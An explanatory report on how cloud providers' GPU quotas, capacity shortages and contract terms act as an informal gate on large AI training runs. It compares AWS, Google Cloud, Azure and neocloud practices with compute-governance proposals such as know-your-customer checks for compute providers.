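# GPU quotas and capacity allocation as an informal gate on large-scale computing

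## What stands between a new cloud account and a large GPU cluster?

Cloud computing companies rent out computers in their data centres over the internet, including graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that were first used for computer graphics and now do most of the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. A GPU quota is the maximum number of these chips that a provider lets one account use. Providers combine quotas with other business rules, such as reviews of requests, priority for established customers and long contracts. Together, these rules amount to commercial rationing of GPUs. Providers adopted them to run their businesses, but the rules also keep most people who open a cloud account from using the large clusters on which companies train the most powerful AI models.

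Suppose a new company, unknown to any cloud provider, opens an account and wants 1,000 H100-class GPUs, meaning Nvidia's H100 or a data-centre AI chip of comparable or greater power, such as the H200 or the newer Blackwell models. The company faces three barriers, and it can clear one and still fail at the next. The first is quota, the number of chips the provider permits the account to use. The second is capacity, because the provider must have that many chips free at the right place and time. The third is contract, because for chips of this class the company will often have to commit to a fixed term and pay for all of it.

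### What the chips are for

Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well. A single chip would take too long, so developers divide the work among many. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines a node as a single computer in a data centre, which may hold several AI chips, and a cluster as a group of linked nodes that can work together on a task. With eight GPUs to a node, a common arrangement, the new company's request for 1,000 GPUs amounts to 125 nodes.

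The links between machines matter as much as the chips. At each training step, every GPU calculates corrections to the model from its share of the work, and the GPUs must pool those corrections before the next step can begin. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes this process on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs in 63 machines, 60 for training and three as spares. Each machine has eight network ports running at 400 gigabits per second, but one slow machine still stalls the whole job because the others must wait for it.

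Larger clusters make the problem worse. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that when training of Apertus, a Swiss language model, was scaled to 4,096 GPUs, exchanging data between the chips limited it more than the chips' speed did. Each small exchange has a fixed delay, and these delays add up even when the network has spare bandwidth. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes new communication software that Meta built for clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs.

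Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training large AI systems required chips in the same physical place. A thousand GPUs scattered in small lots across a dozen cities are therefore a poor substitute for a 1,000-GPU cluster. A company training such a system needs a block of neighbouring machines that are all free at once for weeks, which is much harder to rent than the same number of separate chips.

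Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, typically an addition or a multiplication, and the total for a run depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they are, how long they run and how much of that time goes to useful work. People often confuse this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Regulators are interested in the total because compute providers can estimate it without looking at a customer's data. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that providers already count chip-hours for billing. Frontier-scale training here means a run of about 10^26 FLOP or more. Finishing such a run in a reasonable time takes far more than 1,000 GPUs, so the cluster our newcomer is asking for is small for frontier training, though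 large by ordinary standards.

### Who rents them out, and on what terms

Few AI developers can afford to build their own data centres, so most rent computing power from two main kinds of company. The hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. They sell storage, databases and web hosting alongside GPUs. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, make most of their money from renting out GPUs.

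Both kinds of company offer several forms of rental. With on-demand rental, the customer takes a machine if one is available, pays the standard rate and can return it at any time. Spot rental is cheaper, with discounts of up to 91 per cent at Google Cloud, but the provider may take the machine back at any moment. Reserved capacity is a set of machines that the provider holds for one customer over an agreed period. Google also offers flex-start, under which a customer waits in line and then keeps the machines for up to seven days.

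Fewer of these options suit a long training run. A run on spot machines can survive interruptions if the developer saves its progress often, but each interruption delays it, and the lost machines may not become available again soon. Google separates "general" GPUs, for small-scale work, from "clustered" GPUs, which it places close together to reduce network delay. According to Google Cloud's *Capacity overview*, on-demand rental covers only the general kind. Google recommends a reservation for pre-training a foundation model, the long first stage in which a general-purpose model learns from a very large body of data.

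### Permission: the quota

The company's first attempt will probably fail before the provider looks for a free machine. In the forum post *i need more vcpu for g2.2xlarg*, a newcomer to AWS describes trying to start a single GPU machine of an older type and getting an error message about a "current vCPU limit of 0". AWS counts this limit in virtual processors, or vCPUs, instead of GPUs. A default limit of zero is common for GPUs, though defaults differ by provider and chip.

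To get a higher quota, the customer fills in a form or opens a support ticket, and the provider decides. If the provider raises the limit to 1,000 GPUs, the company has permission to use that many but still has no GPUs. Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas for resources with Azure AI Foundry* calls a quota "a credit limit on Azure resources, not a capacity guarantee". Desai makes almost the same comparison in *GPU Quota vs Capacity*, a support article from the neocloud Crusoe, saying that a higher limit on a credit card puts no money in the account.

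### Stock: the capacity

*Azure capacity planning* (rmmartins, 2025), written by a Microsoft employee who helps start-ups find machines on Azure, distinguishes quota, "a number on paper," from capacity, "what's physically sitting in the racks." Microsoft can raise a customer's quota on request, but it cannot add machines that way. If the region has no machines of the right type, the customer will not get any, however high the quota is.

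Azure returns "QuotaExceeded" when a customer needs a higher limit, and "SkuNotAvailable" or "AllocationFailed" when the machines are not available. AWS's *How do I troubleshoot InsufficientInstanceCapacity errors* lists what a customer can do when machines are unavailable: wait a few minutes, ask for fewer machines, accept another type, or try another of the zones into which AWS divides each region. This advice is sensible for someone running a website but not much use to someone who needs 125 matching machines side by side. AWS adds that the error may appear when a customer asks for a "cluster placement group", its term for machines placed close together.

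Customers might try to avoid shortages by reserving machines in advance, but the terms can mislead. On Azure, a "capacity reservation" holds machines for a customer at the ordinary price, with no minimum term. A "reserved instance" is a commitment to pay for one or three years in return for a discount of up to about 70 per cent. It holds no machines, so a company could sign a three-year commitment and still get a "SkuNotAvailable" error the next morning. Customers also cannot make a capacity reservation for a machine type that has already run out, as rmmartins notes. At AWS, a capacity reservation fails if either the stock or the customer's quota is too small.

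A GPU quota is separate from the supply of available GPUs, but a provider short of chips has an obvious reason to be slow to approve quota increases. On a Microsoft support forum, a customer asked *Why are my all my GPU quota increases failing*, and a respondent blamed high demand and supply problems and advised asking one to three months ahead. A forum reply is weak evidence of company policy, but this one fits Microsoft's statement that it uses quotas partly to respect its capacity limits. It suggests that a refused quota request may reflect the provider's supply more than the customer.

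### Commitment: the contract

Requesting a quota may be the wrong way for our company to get the chips it wants. Desai explains that a Crusoe customer can have a quota of 128 H100s and still be unable to start one machine, because Crusoe does not rent its H100, B200 or GB200 GPUs on demand "under any circumstances". Customers can get them only through a fixed-term contract negotiated with the sales team. Crusoe's support staff pass any tickets requesting these GPUs to sales.

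Crusoe's list includes two versions of Nvidia's older A100 chip. Crusoe rents the plug-in card on demand but requires a contract for the version that goes into dense, tightly linked servers. The chip is much the same in both, but the contract-only version is better suited to large-scale training.

Google Cloud has no standard on-demand quota for the H200, B200, GB200 or GB300, so a customer has no on-demand limit to raise. Of these, only the H200 and B200 have a spot quota that the customer can request, and it risks losing spot machines mid-run. The customer can also book H200 and B200 machines through an online calendar without using quota, but Google Cloud caps these bookings at 90 days and 80 machines, or 640 GPUs at eight per machine, well short of 1,000. For a reservation longer than 90 days, the customer contacts its account team, and Google raises the quota itself before delivering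 the machines on the agreed date. The customer pays for the entire period whether or not it uses the machines.

The order of these barriers can depend on what the customer wants. A customer seeking a few older GPUs needs quota approval before finding out whether any are available, but one seeking a large block of new GPUs signs a contract first, and the quota increase is then a formality. Assessing whether quotas restrain large-scale training therefore requires examining the sales process, in which the provider weighs a customer's money and prospects.

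### A commercial rule with a safety effect

A new customer with no track record and perhaps little cash may well fail to get 1,000 GPUs within a week. Some researchers want providers to turn certain customers away on purpose. Egan and Heim worry that future frontier models could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks or help non-experts design biological weapons, so they propose know-your-customer (KYC) checks, borrowed from banking, for those who rent the most computing power. These checks establish who a customer is and, in some versions, what the service is for. Heim and colleagues go further and argue that providers could act as intermediaries for regulators by keeping records, verifying what large customers do and cutting off those who break the rules, which a provider that owns the machines can always do.

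Governments have been slow to require any of this. When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. In September 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) still described limits on how much computing power a cloud company may supply to certain customers as "potential restrictions". Commercial rationing already operates every day at every large provider, so it can look like an existing safety screen, meaning a check intended to stop or flag customers whose use of computing power could be dangerous.

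Microsoft says it uses quotas to limit fraud and budget overruns and to manage scarce capacity. Google Cloud says it uses them to keep access fair and smooth out sudden spikes in use. Neither company's explanation mentions dangerous training runs. Quotas can still hinder such runs, and that effect may be worth having, but it lasts only as long as the reasons for the quotas. If capacity were no longer scarce, for example, a provider could relax limits it had set because of scarcity, and dangerous runs could then go ahead unless someone was checking for them.

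*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the records providers keep for business reasons, such as chip-hours used and how a customer's GPUs connect to one another, could also be used for oversight. But someone would have to decide to use them that way and determine what to look for.

To work as a good safety screen, rationing would have to stop dangerous customers, including those who are rich, patient and well connected. It would also have to stop those who practise compute structuring, which means dividing a large training run among accounts or providers so that no part looks large. Egan and Heim took the idea from banking, where customers learned to split up cash transactions once banks had to report those above $10,000.

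A good screen would also let harmless customers through. Egan and Heim want a threshold that catches frontier development but is high enough to leave other developers alone. They accept that this would miss some smaller models that carry risks, because they think a scheme covering everyone would burden the industry and make the useful information hard to find. By this standard, it is a flaw in the screen if a university laboratory cannot get 64 GPUs to study crop disease, even if the same rule keeps out many dangerous customers.

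It would also hold at every provider and in every country, whether GPUs were scarce or plentiful. Heim and colleagues concede that their scheme would depend on many countries adopting it, because developers could otherwise move to places with looser oversight. Commercial rationing has the same weakness, and even a single provider has good reason to relax its limits once it has unsold GPUs.

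## How do default limits and quota requests work?

AWS sets limits on a new account before anyone at the company knows what the customer wants to do. *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, part of the guide to AWS's machine rental service, explains that AWS sets these defaults separately for each region and that any attempt to exceed one fails. Google Cloud and Microsoft have similar limits, but the three companies count different things. A limit of 1,000 allows 1,000 chips at Google Cloud, but at AWS it covers only five standard H100 machines, which hold 40 chips in total.

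### AWS: one pool of virtual processors

AWS calls its rented machines instances and sorts them into families by letter. The P family contains the GPU machines meant for large models, while the G family suits graphics and training jobs that fit on one machine, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 FAQs*. AWS sets each family's limit in vCPUs, which measure a machine's ordinary processor capacity rather than its GPUs. To find out how many GPUs a limit allows, a customer has to look up how many vCPUs each machine has.

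The standard H100 machine, the p5.48xlarge, has eight GPUs and 192 vCPUs, according to AWS's published specifications. Customers must rent whole machines, so the number they can run is their vCPU limit divided by 192, rounded down. A limit below 192 permits no machines, a limit of 192 permits one, and a limit of 384 permits two. A new customer who wants 1,000 GPUs needs 125 machines, which requires a limit of 24,000 vCPUs.

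AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase for my EC2* advises customers to add a buffer of 10 to 30 per cent to what they expect to use, so our newcomer could reasonably request between 26,400 and 31,200 vCPUs. The upper figure would cover 162 machines, or 1,296 GPUs.

All P machines share one on-demand limit, whatever chip they contain. Jamison (2026), in *AWS EC2 & SageMaker GPU Instance Quota Increase Assistant*, lists machines with A100, H100, H200 and Blackwell chips under a single quota code. (The *Assistant* is a set of chatbot instructions in AWS's library for start-ups, so it is less authoritative than the formal documentation.) AWS presents the shared limit as a convenience. In its example, a customer gets a limit large enough to test two A100 machines at 96 vCPUs each, then runs one B200 machine at 192 vCPUs instead. AWS asks customers to name the machine types in the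 request, but they can switch types afterwards without submitting another request.

This makes the vCPU a poor measure of computing power. AWS lists an eight-GPU A100 machine at 2,496 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and an eight-GPU H100 machine at 8,000 trillion. One H100 machine uses as much quota as two A100 machines but is about 1.6 times as fast as the pair. The newer, faster eight-GPU B200 machine also counts as 192 vCPUs. A limit that AWS approved for one generation of chips can therefore permit much more computing on the next, without another request from the customer.

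The AWS quota also applies only to the machines an account is running at a given moment, not to how long they run. A customer with a quota of 192 vCPUs can run eight H100s for an afternoon or for a year. The quota therefore caps the number of chips in a training run but not the run's total FLOP.

AWS applies the on-demand limit to each account in each region, according to its *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*. An account with a limit of 192 vCPUs in Ohio and another 192 in Oregon can run 16 H100s, eight in each region, but the regions are too far apart for the GPUs to form one cluster. The customer also has to request each allowance separately. Reserved machines count towards the limit even when unused, but stopped machines do not.

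Spot machines have their own limits. A customer with a limit of 24,000 on-demand vCPUs may not be allowed to run any spot machines, and pending spot requests count towards the spot limit too. Jamison lists one spot limit for the H100 and H200 machines and another for older GPUs. SageMaker, AWS's managed service for building and training models, has additional limits for each machine type and each kind of use.

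Capacity Blocks, which are short reservations that customers book in advance, have their own limits. Machines in a block do not count toward the on-demand limit, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*. AWS allows at most 64 machines in one block and 256 across all blocks, so 1,000 GPUs would take at least two blocks. The 256-machine limit covers all accounts in a customer's "organization", AWS's term for a group of linked accounts. On-demand limits apply to each account separately, so a company with three accounts has three on-demand limits in each region.

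### Google Cloud: a limit for each chip and one for all of them

Google Cloud counts GPUs directly, which makes its limits easier to read. They apply to a project, the container in which a customer groups its machines and data. Google Cloud's *Allocation quotas* describes a limit for each GPU model in each region and an overall limit, called "GPUs (all regions)", on the project's use of GPUs of all types in all regions.

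A customer needs room under both the regional limit and the all-regions limit. In Google's example for ordinary processors, a project that has 48 vCPUs left in one region but only 32 left under its all-regions limit can start only 32. Similarly, a project with permission for 1,000 H100s in Iowa could start only eight if its all-regions GPU limit were eight. That limit would also stop it from collecting eight GPUs in each of a dozen regions, which AWS's regional limits would allow.

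Google's permission to use one chip does not carry over to another, whereas permission within AWS's P family does. A customer approved for A100s has to apply again before it can start an H100, so Google receives a new request when a customer moves to a more powerful chip. Google even has two separate standard limits for the H100, one for A3 Mega machines and one that covers A3 High and A3 Edge.

If a project has never requested a spot quota, its spot machines use the standard one. Once Google grants a spot quota, the project's spot machines can use only that quota from then on. A project with a standard limit of 64 H100s could therefore accidentally cut its spot allowance from 64 to eight if it requested a spot quota of eight and Google granted it.

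Some discounts also depend on quota. A customer can get a lower price by committing to use particular resources for a period, but if those resources include GPUs, the customer must first have quota for both the commitment and the chips it covers. Commitments to spend a certain amount of money need no quota.

### Azure: cores by region and machine family

Microsoft sets Azure limits in cores for each combination of region and machine family. The limits ordinarily belong to a subscription, the unit through which a customer pays for and manages its Azure services. A large company may have many subscriptions, and Microsoft's *Submit an Azure Quota Group limit increase request* explains how it can instead group them and request a limit for the whole group. The company can then distribute the approved cores among the subscriptions itself. Microsoft applies the same checks to a group's request as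 to a single subscription's.

Some Azure subscriptions have no access to a given region, or to particular zones within it, and the customer has to request that access separately from quota. Until Microsoft grants it, our newcomer could have enough quota for the right machines there and still be unable to start them, even if they are in stock.

### What a new account starts with

As of August 2026, the guide to the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, a version of AWS for European customers, lists a default of 0 vCPUs for on-demand machines in the P and G families and for those with AWS's own Trainium training chips. Ordinary machines without GPUs start at 5 vCPUs, so a new customer can run a small website at once but cannot start a GPU machine. AWS's *Spot Instance quotas*, from the company's worldwide guide, gives the same defaults for spot machines in the P family (0) and ordinary spot machines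 (5).

AWS gives conflicting figures for its default limits. Its FAQ lists a default of 128 vCPUs for on-demand P machines and 1,152 for ordinary ones, though it warns that new accounts may start lower. In *Vcpu limit in ec2 instances*, on AWS's forum, a customer reported finding a default of 5 for ordinary machines instead of the FAQ's 1,152. The FAQ's table is probably out of date, because it covers only six groups of machines while the current guide covers ten, and the text around it describes AWS's switch from counting machines to counting vCPUs as still under way.

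A default of zero also fits the error message that the newcomer in *i need more vcpu for g2.2xlarg* received, and it matches an independent list by AWS Fundamentals. The list also gives 0 for every Capacity Block limit in the P family. It marks 224 of the service's 230 limits as adjustable, including all those for P machines, so AWS is prepared to raise these limits from zero.

Even if the FAQ were right, a new customer could not start a standard H100 machine, which needs 192 vCPUs when the limit would be 128. The customer could run one A100 machine, or up to eight of the single-H100 machines that AWS introduced in August 2025, which use 16 vCPUs each. Those eight would lack the fast direct links that join the GPUs inside the standard machine. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Single GPU P5 instances are now generally available* (2025) named only five regions where customers could rent the single-H100 machines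 on demand (London, Mumbai, Jakarta, Tokyo and São Paulo).

Google's *Allocation quotas* page lists its GPU limits by name but doesn't give their starting values, which Google says vary by project. The evidence for a default of zero comes from customers. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a user on Google's developer forum reported an all-regions limit of 0 and regional limits of 0 for two smaller chips, the T4 and the L4, though one project doesn't show what every new customer gets.

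Small providers can be more generous. According to *Quota Management*, Parasail gives every user a default of four GPUs of any type, including H100s. This limit applies to the combined total across its Batch and Dedicated services, which customers use to run AI models. If a user already running two H100s submits a job that needs eight, Parasail rejects it. A model set to scale from one GPU to six as demand grows stops at four.

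| Limit | Default | Kind of evidence | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, P family, on demand | 0 vCPUs | Official guide, European edition (AWS) | August 2026 |
| AWS, P family, on demand | 128 vCPUs, possibly less for new accounts | Official FAQ, probably outdated (AWS) | July 2026 |
| AWS, P family, spot | 0 vCPUs | Official guide, worldwide edition (AWS) | July 2026 |
| AWS, P family, Capacity Blocks | 0 | Independent list (AWS Fundamentals) | May 2026 |
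| Google Cloud, GPUs in all regions | 0 GPUs | One user's report (*Unable to increase GPU quota*) | April 2026 |
| Parasail, all GPUs | 4 GPUs | Official documentation (Parasail) | May 2026 |

Default quotas can change without much notice. Google Cloud says it introduces new defaults gradually, and that during the change a customer's screen may show the new value while the old one still applies. AWS says new or little-used accounts may have quotas below the published defaults.

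### From the form to an answer

To ask AWS for a higher GPU limit, a customer opens the Service Quotas page, chooses the limit called "Running On-Demand P instances", enters a new value and submits the request. The request first appears as "Pending". If the status changes to "Quota requested", the customer sees a case number from AWS Support and can follow the case there.

AWS usually approves smaller quota increases automatically and sends larger ones to Support, according to the edition of its *Requesting a quota increase* for its Chinese regions. *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management*, an AWS guide for all regions, describes the same division and says that staff may need to process larger requests by hand. Neither guide gives the threshold between the two. An increase from 0 to 24,000 vCPUs is surely large, but a customer asking for its first 192 cannot tell from the guides whether anyone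 will read the request.

When Support reviews a request, it can approve it, refuse it or approve part of it. A partial approval may be too small for a large training run. If our newcomer asked for 24,000 vCPUs and received 1,920, it would have permission for ten machines with 80 GPUs in total, enough for many research projects but far less than the cluster it wanted. It could then use that quota and ask for more.

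The wait for a quota increase is usually short. Jamison gives a typical range of 15 minutes to 48 hours, and AWS says an increase may take a couple of days to come into effect. Neither figure includes any wait for machines to become available.

AWS may want to know what the machines are for. The FAQ tells customers to include their use case when they request a quota increase, and an answer on AWS's forum, *in general how receptive is amazon to service quotas increase requests*, warns that staff may reject a large request if its purpose is unclear. Jamison attributes refusals to low past usage on the account or too large an increase, and suggests asking for a smaller one or giving Support a business case.

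A Google Cloud customer may have to submit two requests for the same GPUs. Google Cloud's *GPU quota* describes the process for H100s on its Confidential VMs, which add protection for the customer's data. The customer first requests a new spot limit for H100s in a chosen region, entering the number of GPUs, and then does the same for the all-regions limit. If Google approves, it sends an email, and the new limit should appear about 15 minutes later. If the request fails, the customer may get an email explaining how to reapply.

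The process can also stop before the customer submits a request. *Unable to increase GPU quota* is an account by a user who was adapting a Korean text-to-speech model and wanted one T4 or L4 for 50 to 100 hours a month, at an estimated cost of $35 to $140. The project had active billing, but when the user tried to raise the all-regions limit, Google's form displayed "Enter a new quota value between 0 and 0", so it would accept only zero, the existing limit. The user then submitted the request with a typed command and received an automatic reply that Google could not grant the quota "at this moment".

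The post includes no explanation from Google, and something specific to that account may have caused the refusal. But it does show that an automatic check can reject a request for a single modest GPU even when the user has explained why they want it. Nothing in the messages indicated that the project's purpose played any part in the refusal.

Azure customers can pursue a refused quota request by opening a support ticket. According to Microsoft, a customer requesting an increase for a group of subscriptions specifies the region, the machine family and the new limit. If the request fails, the customer sees the notice "We were unable to adjust your quota" beside a button for creating a support ticket. The request details carry over to the ticket, and the customer adds a preferred contact method.

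Some quota requests, such as those for H100s at Crusoe, turn into sales negotiations in which the customer has to discuss how many GPUs it will commit to and for how long.

Parasail is unusually clear about when it wants an explanation. Users who need more than the default of four GPUs fill in a form. They can request up to eight without giving a reason, but above eight they must explain in detail what they need the GPUs for. That threshold is one ordinary node, less than a hundredth of the size of our newcomer's cluster. Parasail does not say how it uses the explanations.

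Customers of the hyperscalers may also get higher limits without asking. AWS says it raises on-demand quotas automatically as an account's use grows, and Google says a project's quotas may increase over time in the same way. AWS (2025) has since added a Service Quotas feature that adjusts limits automatically for customers who would rather not monitor them. AWS does not say how quickly GPU limits rise. An account with a P limit of 0 has no P usage to increase, so its first increase will probably still require a request. After that, a customer who keeps its machines busy may get permission to run more without anyone at AWS asking what they are used for.

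## Why do providers set quotas, and what does a review find out?

AWS, Google and Microsoft say they set quotas to avoid sudden load on their systems, surprise bills, fraud and promising more machines than they have. Cloud providers tend to raise limits for customers who already use a lot and to refuse increases to those who use little, which fits these aims but would be an odd way to look for dangerous customers. A reviewer would want different facts about the customer for each aim.

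### Load, bills, fraud and stock

Many customers share a provider's networks, storage and control software, so one customer who starts many machines at once can slow down the rest. Google Cloud says its quotas protect users by "preventing the overloading of services". AWS's *Introducing Service Quotas* (2019) also lists reliable service for everyone as the first purpose of quotas, and AWS's *How do I increase my service quotas* adds that they prevent customers from accidentally starting more machines than they need. A reviewer worried about load would want to know how many machines the customer will run, where, and whether it will start them together. AWS asks for some of this information, telling customers who want to test several kinds of machine to state whether they will run them in parallel or one at a time.

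AWS tells new customers that quotas also "decrease the chance of large bills" after an unexpected jump in use. A reviewer concerned about large bills would compare the cost of the requested capacity with the customer's past spending and budget. Virtualization Review (2021) describes a possible example. AWS refused the author's request for a dedicated machine when the budget set on the account was smaller than the machine's monthly cost. It approved the request after the author raised the budget, though the author could not prove that the budget was the reason.

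Such limits also protect the provider, because a customer who cannot pay a surprise bill leaves it with a bad debt. In *New account stuck at 0 TPM/RPM for all Bedrock models*, a 2026 thread on AWS's forum, an AWS employee wrote that quotas "protect customers and AWS". In *Problem launching instance of EC2 server for GPU intensive applications*, a game developer reported that AWS had refused a GPU increase because it could lead to large fees, even though the developer held about $1,000 in credit. An AWS engineer suggested a GPU machine at $1.12 an hour, which the credit would have covered for about 890 hours. But a quota does not limit hours, so a developer who forgot to switch the machine off could still have run up a debt.

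Microsoft is the most direct about fraud. *Manage and increase quotas and limits for resources with Azure Machine Learning* lists preventing "budget overruns due to fraud" as a purpose of quotas, and Microsoft uses the same wording in the documentation for its Chinese cloud. Microsoft does not say which kinds of fraud it means, but one obvious candidate is mining cryptocurrency on GPUs rented with a stolen card or through someone else's hacked account. The thief keeps the coins, the cardholder disputes the charge, and the provider may never get its money.

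If the thief runs *N* machines at *p* dollars an hour each, and *t* hours pass before anyone notices, the unpaid bill is *N* × *p* × *t*. The quota caps *N*, so a default of zero for GPUs keeps the thief from running the most expensive machines. The provider loses little business, since most new customers never ask for them. This plausibly explains why GPU defaults are so low, but AWS, Google and Microsoft do not mention stolen cards or cryptocurrency mining in their general explanations of quotas. AWS's answer in *How to access g4dn.8xlarge , quota increase only allows me 8 vCPU* gives only "security reasons" for the lower limits on new accounts.

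To guard against fraud, a reviewer would want proof of identity, a working payment method, a record of paid bills and no history of misconduct. When Google allocates resources, it considers a customer's previous usage, any earlier penalties for abuse, and what most legitimate customers use, according to its *How to request more project quota*.

The remaining reason for quotas is to ration scarce hardware, which Microsoft cites alongside preventing fraud. To ration a small number of chips, a provider would need to know which machine the customer wants, in which region and for how long, and whether another type would do. Two customers in *AWS limit increase denied* reported that by April 2022 AWS was refusing requests for GPU machines, citing exceptional demand.

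Scarcity also gives the provider a reason to consider what each customer is worth to it. In *How can I get GPU quota?*, someone at a small company complained that AWS had repeatedly refused it one or two GPU machines. The same person had professional access to multinationals' accounts with quota for thousands of GPUs in the same regions, and so did not believe that AWS had run out. AWS could still have been short of GPUs, because a provider with few spare chips may hold them for its larger customers. AWS advised the small company to take its detailed use case to an account manager, who works in sales.

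### The account's record

Google describes its review more fully than AWS or Microsoft does. According to Google Cloud, automated systems evaluate most requests, using criteria that include resource availability and how long the customer has used the service. Google keeps the full criteria secret, which it says is fair to all customers and prevents attempts to manipulate the process. It sometimes passes a request to human reviewers, who also follow criteria but can consider the customer's circumstances.

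Google may also ask for payment in advance, which later appears as credit on the customer's account. This removes much of the risk that the customer will not pay, but Google learns almost nothing from it about what the customer will do with the machines.

The clearest sign of what the automated systems look for is a refusal that a customer with a paid account posted in *How to increase Nvidia T4 CPUs quota for new paid users?*. It begins "Based on your service usage history, you are not eligible". Another forum member took this to mean that Google wanted one or two fully paid months and active use of services other than GPUs. Google has not confirmed those figures.

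AWS advises new customers to use at least 90 per cent of their smaller quotas before asking for larger ones. In the thread about Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted AI models, support staff similarly advised a customer to use other services more and establish a steady pattern over at least one billing cycle. The customer could not build a record on Bedrock itself because its limit there was zero. In May 2026, AWS similarly refused a request from Ziva, a company that had moved to a paid support plan while trying to get more Bedrock quota. AWS wanted "a broader window of usage" before it would reconsider.

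A customer who starts with no GPU quota must build its record on ordinary machines. A few months of running and paying for web servers shows that the customer pays its bills, but it is weak evidence of whether the customer can manage a GPU cluster, and it doesn't show what the customer would train on one.

*New startups can't acquire cloud resources* compares a new AWS account with an old one. Its author works at a firm that launches several start-ups a year. Getting increases on the new account took weeks of correspondence and promises that the new company could afford the machines. The author's personal account, opened in 2009 and with a long payment history, had higher limits than the author would ever need. The same person was behind both accounts, so the difference in treatment came from the accounts' records rather than from anything AWS knew about the person's intentions.

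A long payment record is not always enough to get a quota increase. In *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, an independent contractor, miend, reported automatic refusals despite having paid bills for years. The contractor wanted the cheapest GPU available for a short demonstration. Google's sales team said it could not help because the project was personal and did not belong to an organisation. The contractor had never had trouble getting higher quotas while working in larger teams.

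Sometimes a third party can make up for a missing record. In *My request limit is set to 0 for all GPU instances*, a forum thread started by Dipjyoti around 2017, students on a fast.ai machine-learning course discussed how to get GPU machines from AWS. The organisers had collected the students' account numbers in a spreadsheet, and AWS had raised the limits on about 75 per cent of those accounts. One piece of advice was to mention the course in the request, because AWS knew to look for it.

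Microsoft also varies Azure quotas by type of subscription. For machine learning, new subscriptions start with 24 to 300 ordinary processor cores per region, depending on how the customer pays, and a GPU quota of zero.

### The stated use

Reviewers ask what the machines are for. In *Quota increase appeal*, after AWS had refused a request from Rebelo, an amateur 3D modeller, a reply from AWS recommended explaining the type of modelling, why it needed that particular machine, and how long and how often it would run. SkyPilot is a tool that runs AI jobs on several clouds, and its guide *Requesting Quota Increase* tells users to answer any emails from reviewers about how they will use the machines. These explanations help a reviewer judge whether the customer has asked for the right type of machine and a sensible number.

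Microsoft has the most detailed list of questions, though it is for customers who want to run finished models for users, not train new ones. Microsoft asks for the kind of workload (such as text or images), the expected requests per second, the target response time and the number of machines. It also asks whether the customer has tested the chosen machine and has the budget for it. Microsoft can raise the limit on the total number of machines and clusters from 500 to 2,500 per region, but the customer must supply a "business justification".

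Google has a form for customers who want more projects, which is separate from its process for GPU requests. The customer chooses a reason from a menu, such as keeping different clients' work separate, and lists its billing accounts. To help with "verification", Google suggests giving the identifiers of other projects the customer has paid for, or the name of a contact in Google's sales team, both of which Google can check in its own records. Google's Trust & Safety team signs the confirmation.

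A stated use is much harder to check. AWS, Google and Microsoft do not appear to have published any procedure for verifying a customer's description or comparing it with what the customer later runs. Staff may do some of this privately, but a reviewer has no documented way to tell a company that wants 64 GPUs to study crop disease from one that falsely claims the same purpose.

None of these forms includes a question about how large a model the customer plans to train, what dangerous abilities it might have, or how the customer would test and secure it. Jamison's chatbot instructions for AWS customers come closest, since they call for the "expected workload size" and how long the customer needs the machines, but they help a customer prepare a request and are not AWS's review form. A reviewer could roughly estimate a training run's total FLOP from the number of GPUs and the length of the job,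 but AWS does not say that its reviewers do this.

Google keeps its criteria secret, so nobody outside the company can rule out that safety is one of them. A human reviewer at any provider might also stop at an alarming description, but would be relying on what the customer chose to write.

### Three refusals

In 2025 a student developer wanted one T4, a small and fairly old GPU, for a college project on Google Cloud. The student recounts in *A Student's Detailed 2-Day Journey* that the account was paid, but the quota page would not accept an increase from zero to one and directed the student to the sales team. The student opened a support case. The next day Google asked for government identification and verified the student's identity within minutes, but the same error remained. After nearly three days, billing support replied that it did not handle quotas and recommended contacting sales.

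Google gave the student no reason. The error resembles the one that refers to usage history, so the most likely explanation is that the student had too little of it. Google had just verified the student's identity, as a KYC scheme would require, but this made no difference to the quota.

In the Azure case, Vo Van Nam DaNang Speech (2026, *Quota increase for A100/A10 GPUs in West US 3/East US 2*) had $9,000 in sponsorship credits for research on AI in finance. The customer wanted 24 to 48 cores, enough for one or two A100s, to fine-tune (further train) ModernBERT-Large, a small existing language model. Azure's automated tool rejected the requests.

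A volunteer moderator on Microsoft's forum said that sponsorship subscriptions are generally not eligible for GPU machines, whatever their credit balance, because demand is high. A Microsoft moderator who replied two weeks later did not mention such a rule and recommended asking for a manual review. One member of Microsoft's staff told Onyango (2026), in *Request GPU Startup classification + GPU quota for Azure ML training*, that a start-up's sponsored subscription needed a "GPU Startup" label, but another later reported that start-up subscriptions were already eligible. The rule is therefore uncertain, but the volunteer's version makes commercial sense because free credits bring in no new money and a paying customer could use the same scarce GPU.

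The best-documented refusal is one AWS sent to a new customer, who posted it in the fast.ai thread. The customer, who lived in Morocco, had asked to run a single-GPU machine in Ireland. AWS replied that the account was "relatively new" and had seen little use, and that the customer should first use the capacity it already had. It said the limits were there to help customers build up gradually and avoid large bills. The customer then found that the account could already run five machines of the same type in Virginia. The account's age and usage were the same in both regions, so the difference must have come from how AWS sets limits in each one.

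AWS was still giving this explanation years later. In *Instance launch failed*, a forum post from about 2025, a researcher asked for 16 vCPUs, enough for one small GPU machine. AWS refused after two hours, with the same advice about building up gradually. A reply on the forum pointed out that the researcher had requested a spot quota but needed an on-demand one, a mistake that the quoted AWS explanation did not mention.

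### Credit risk and danger

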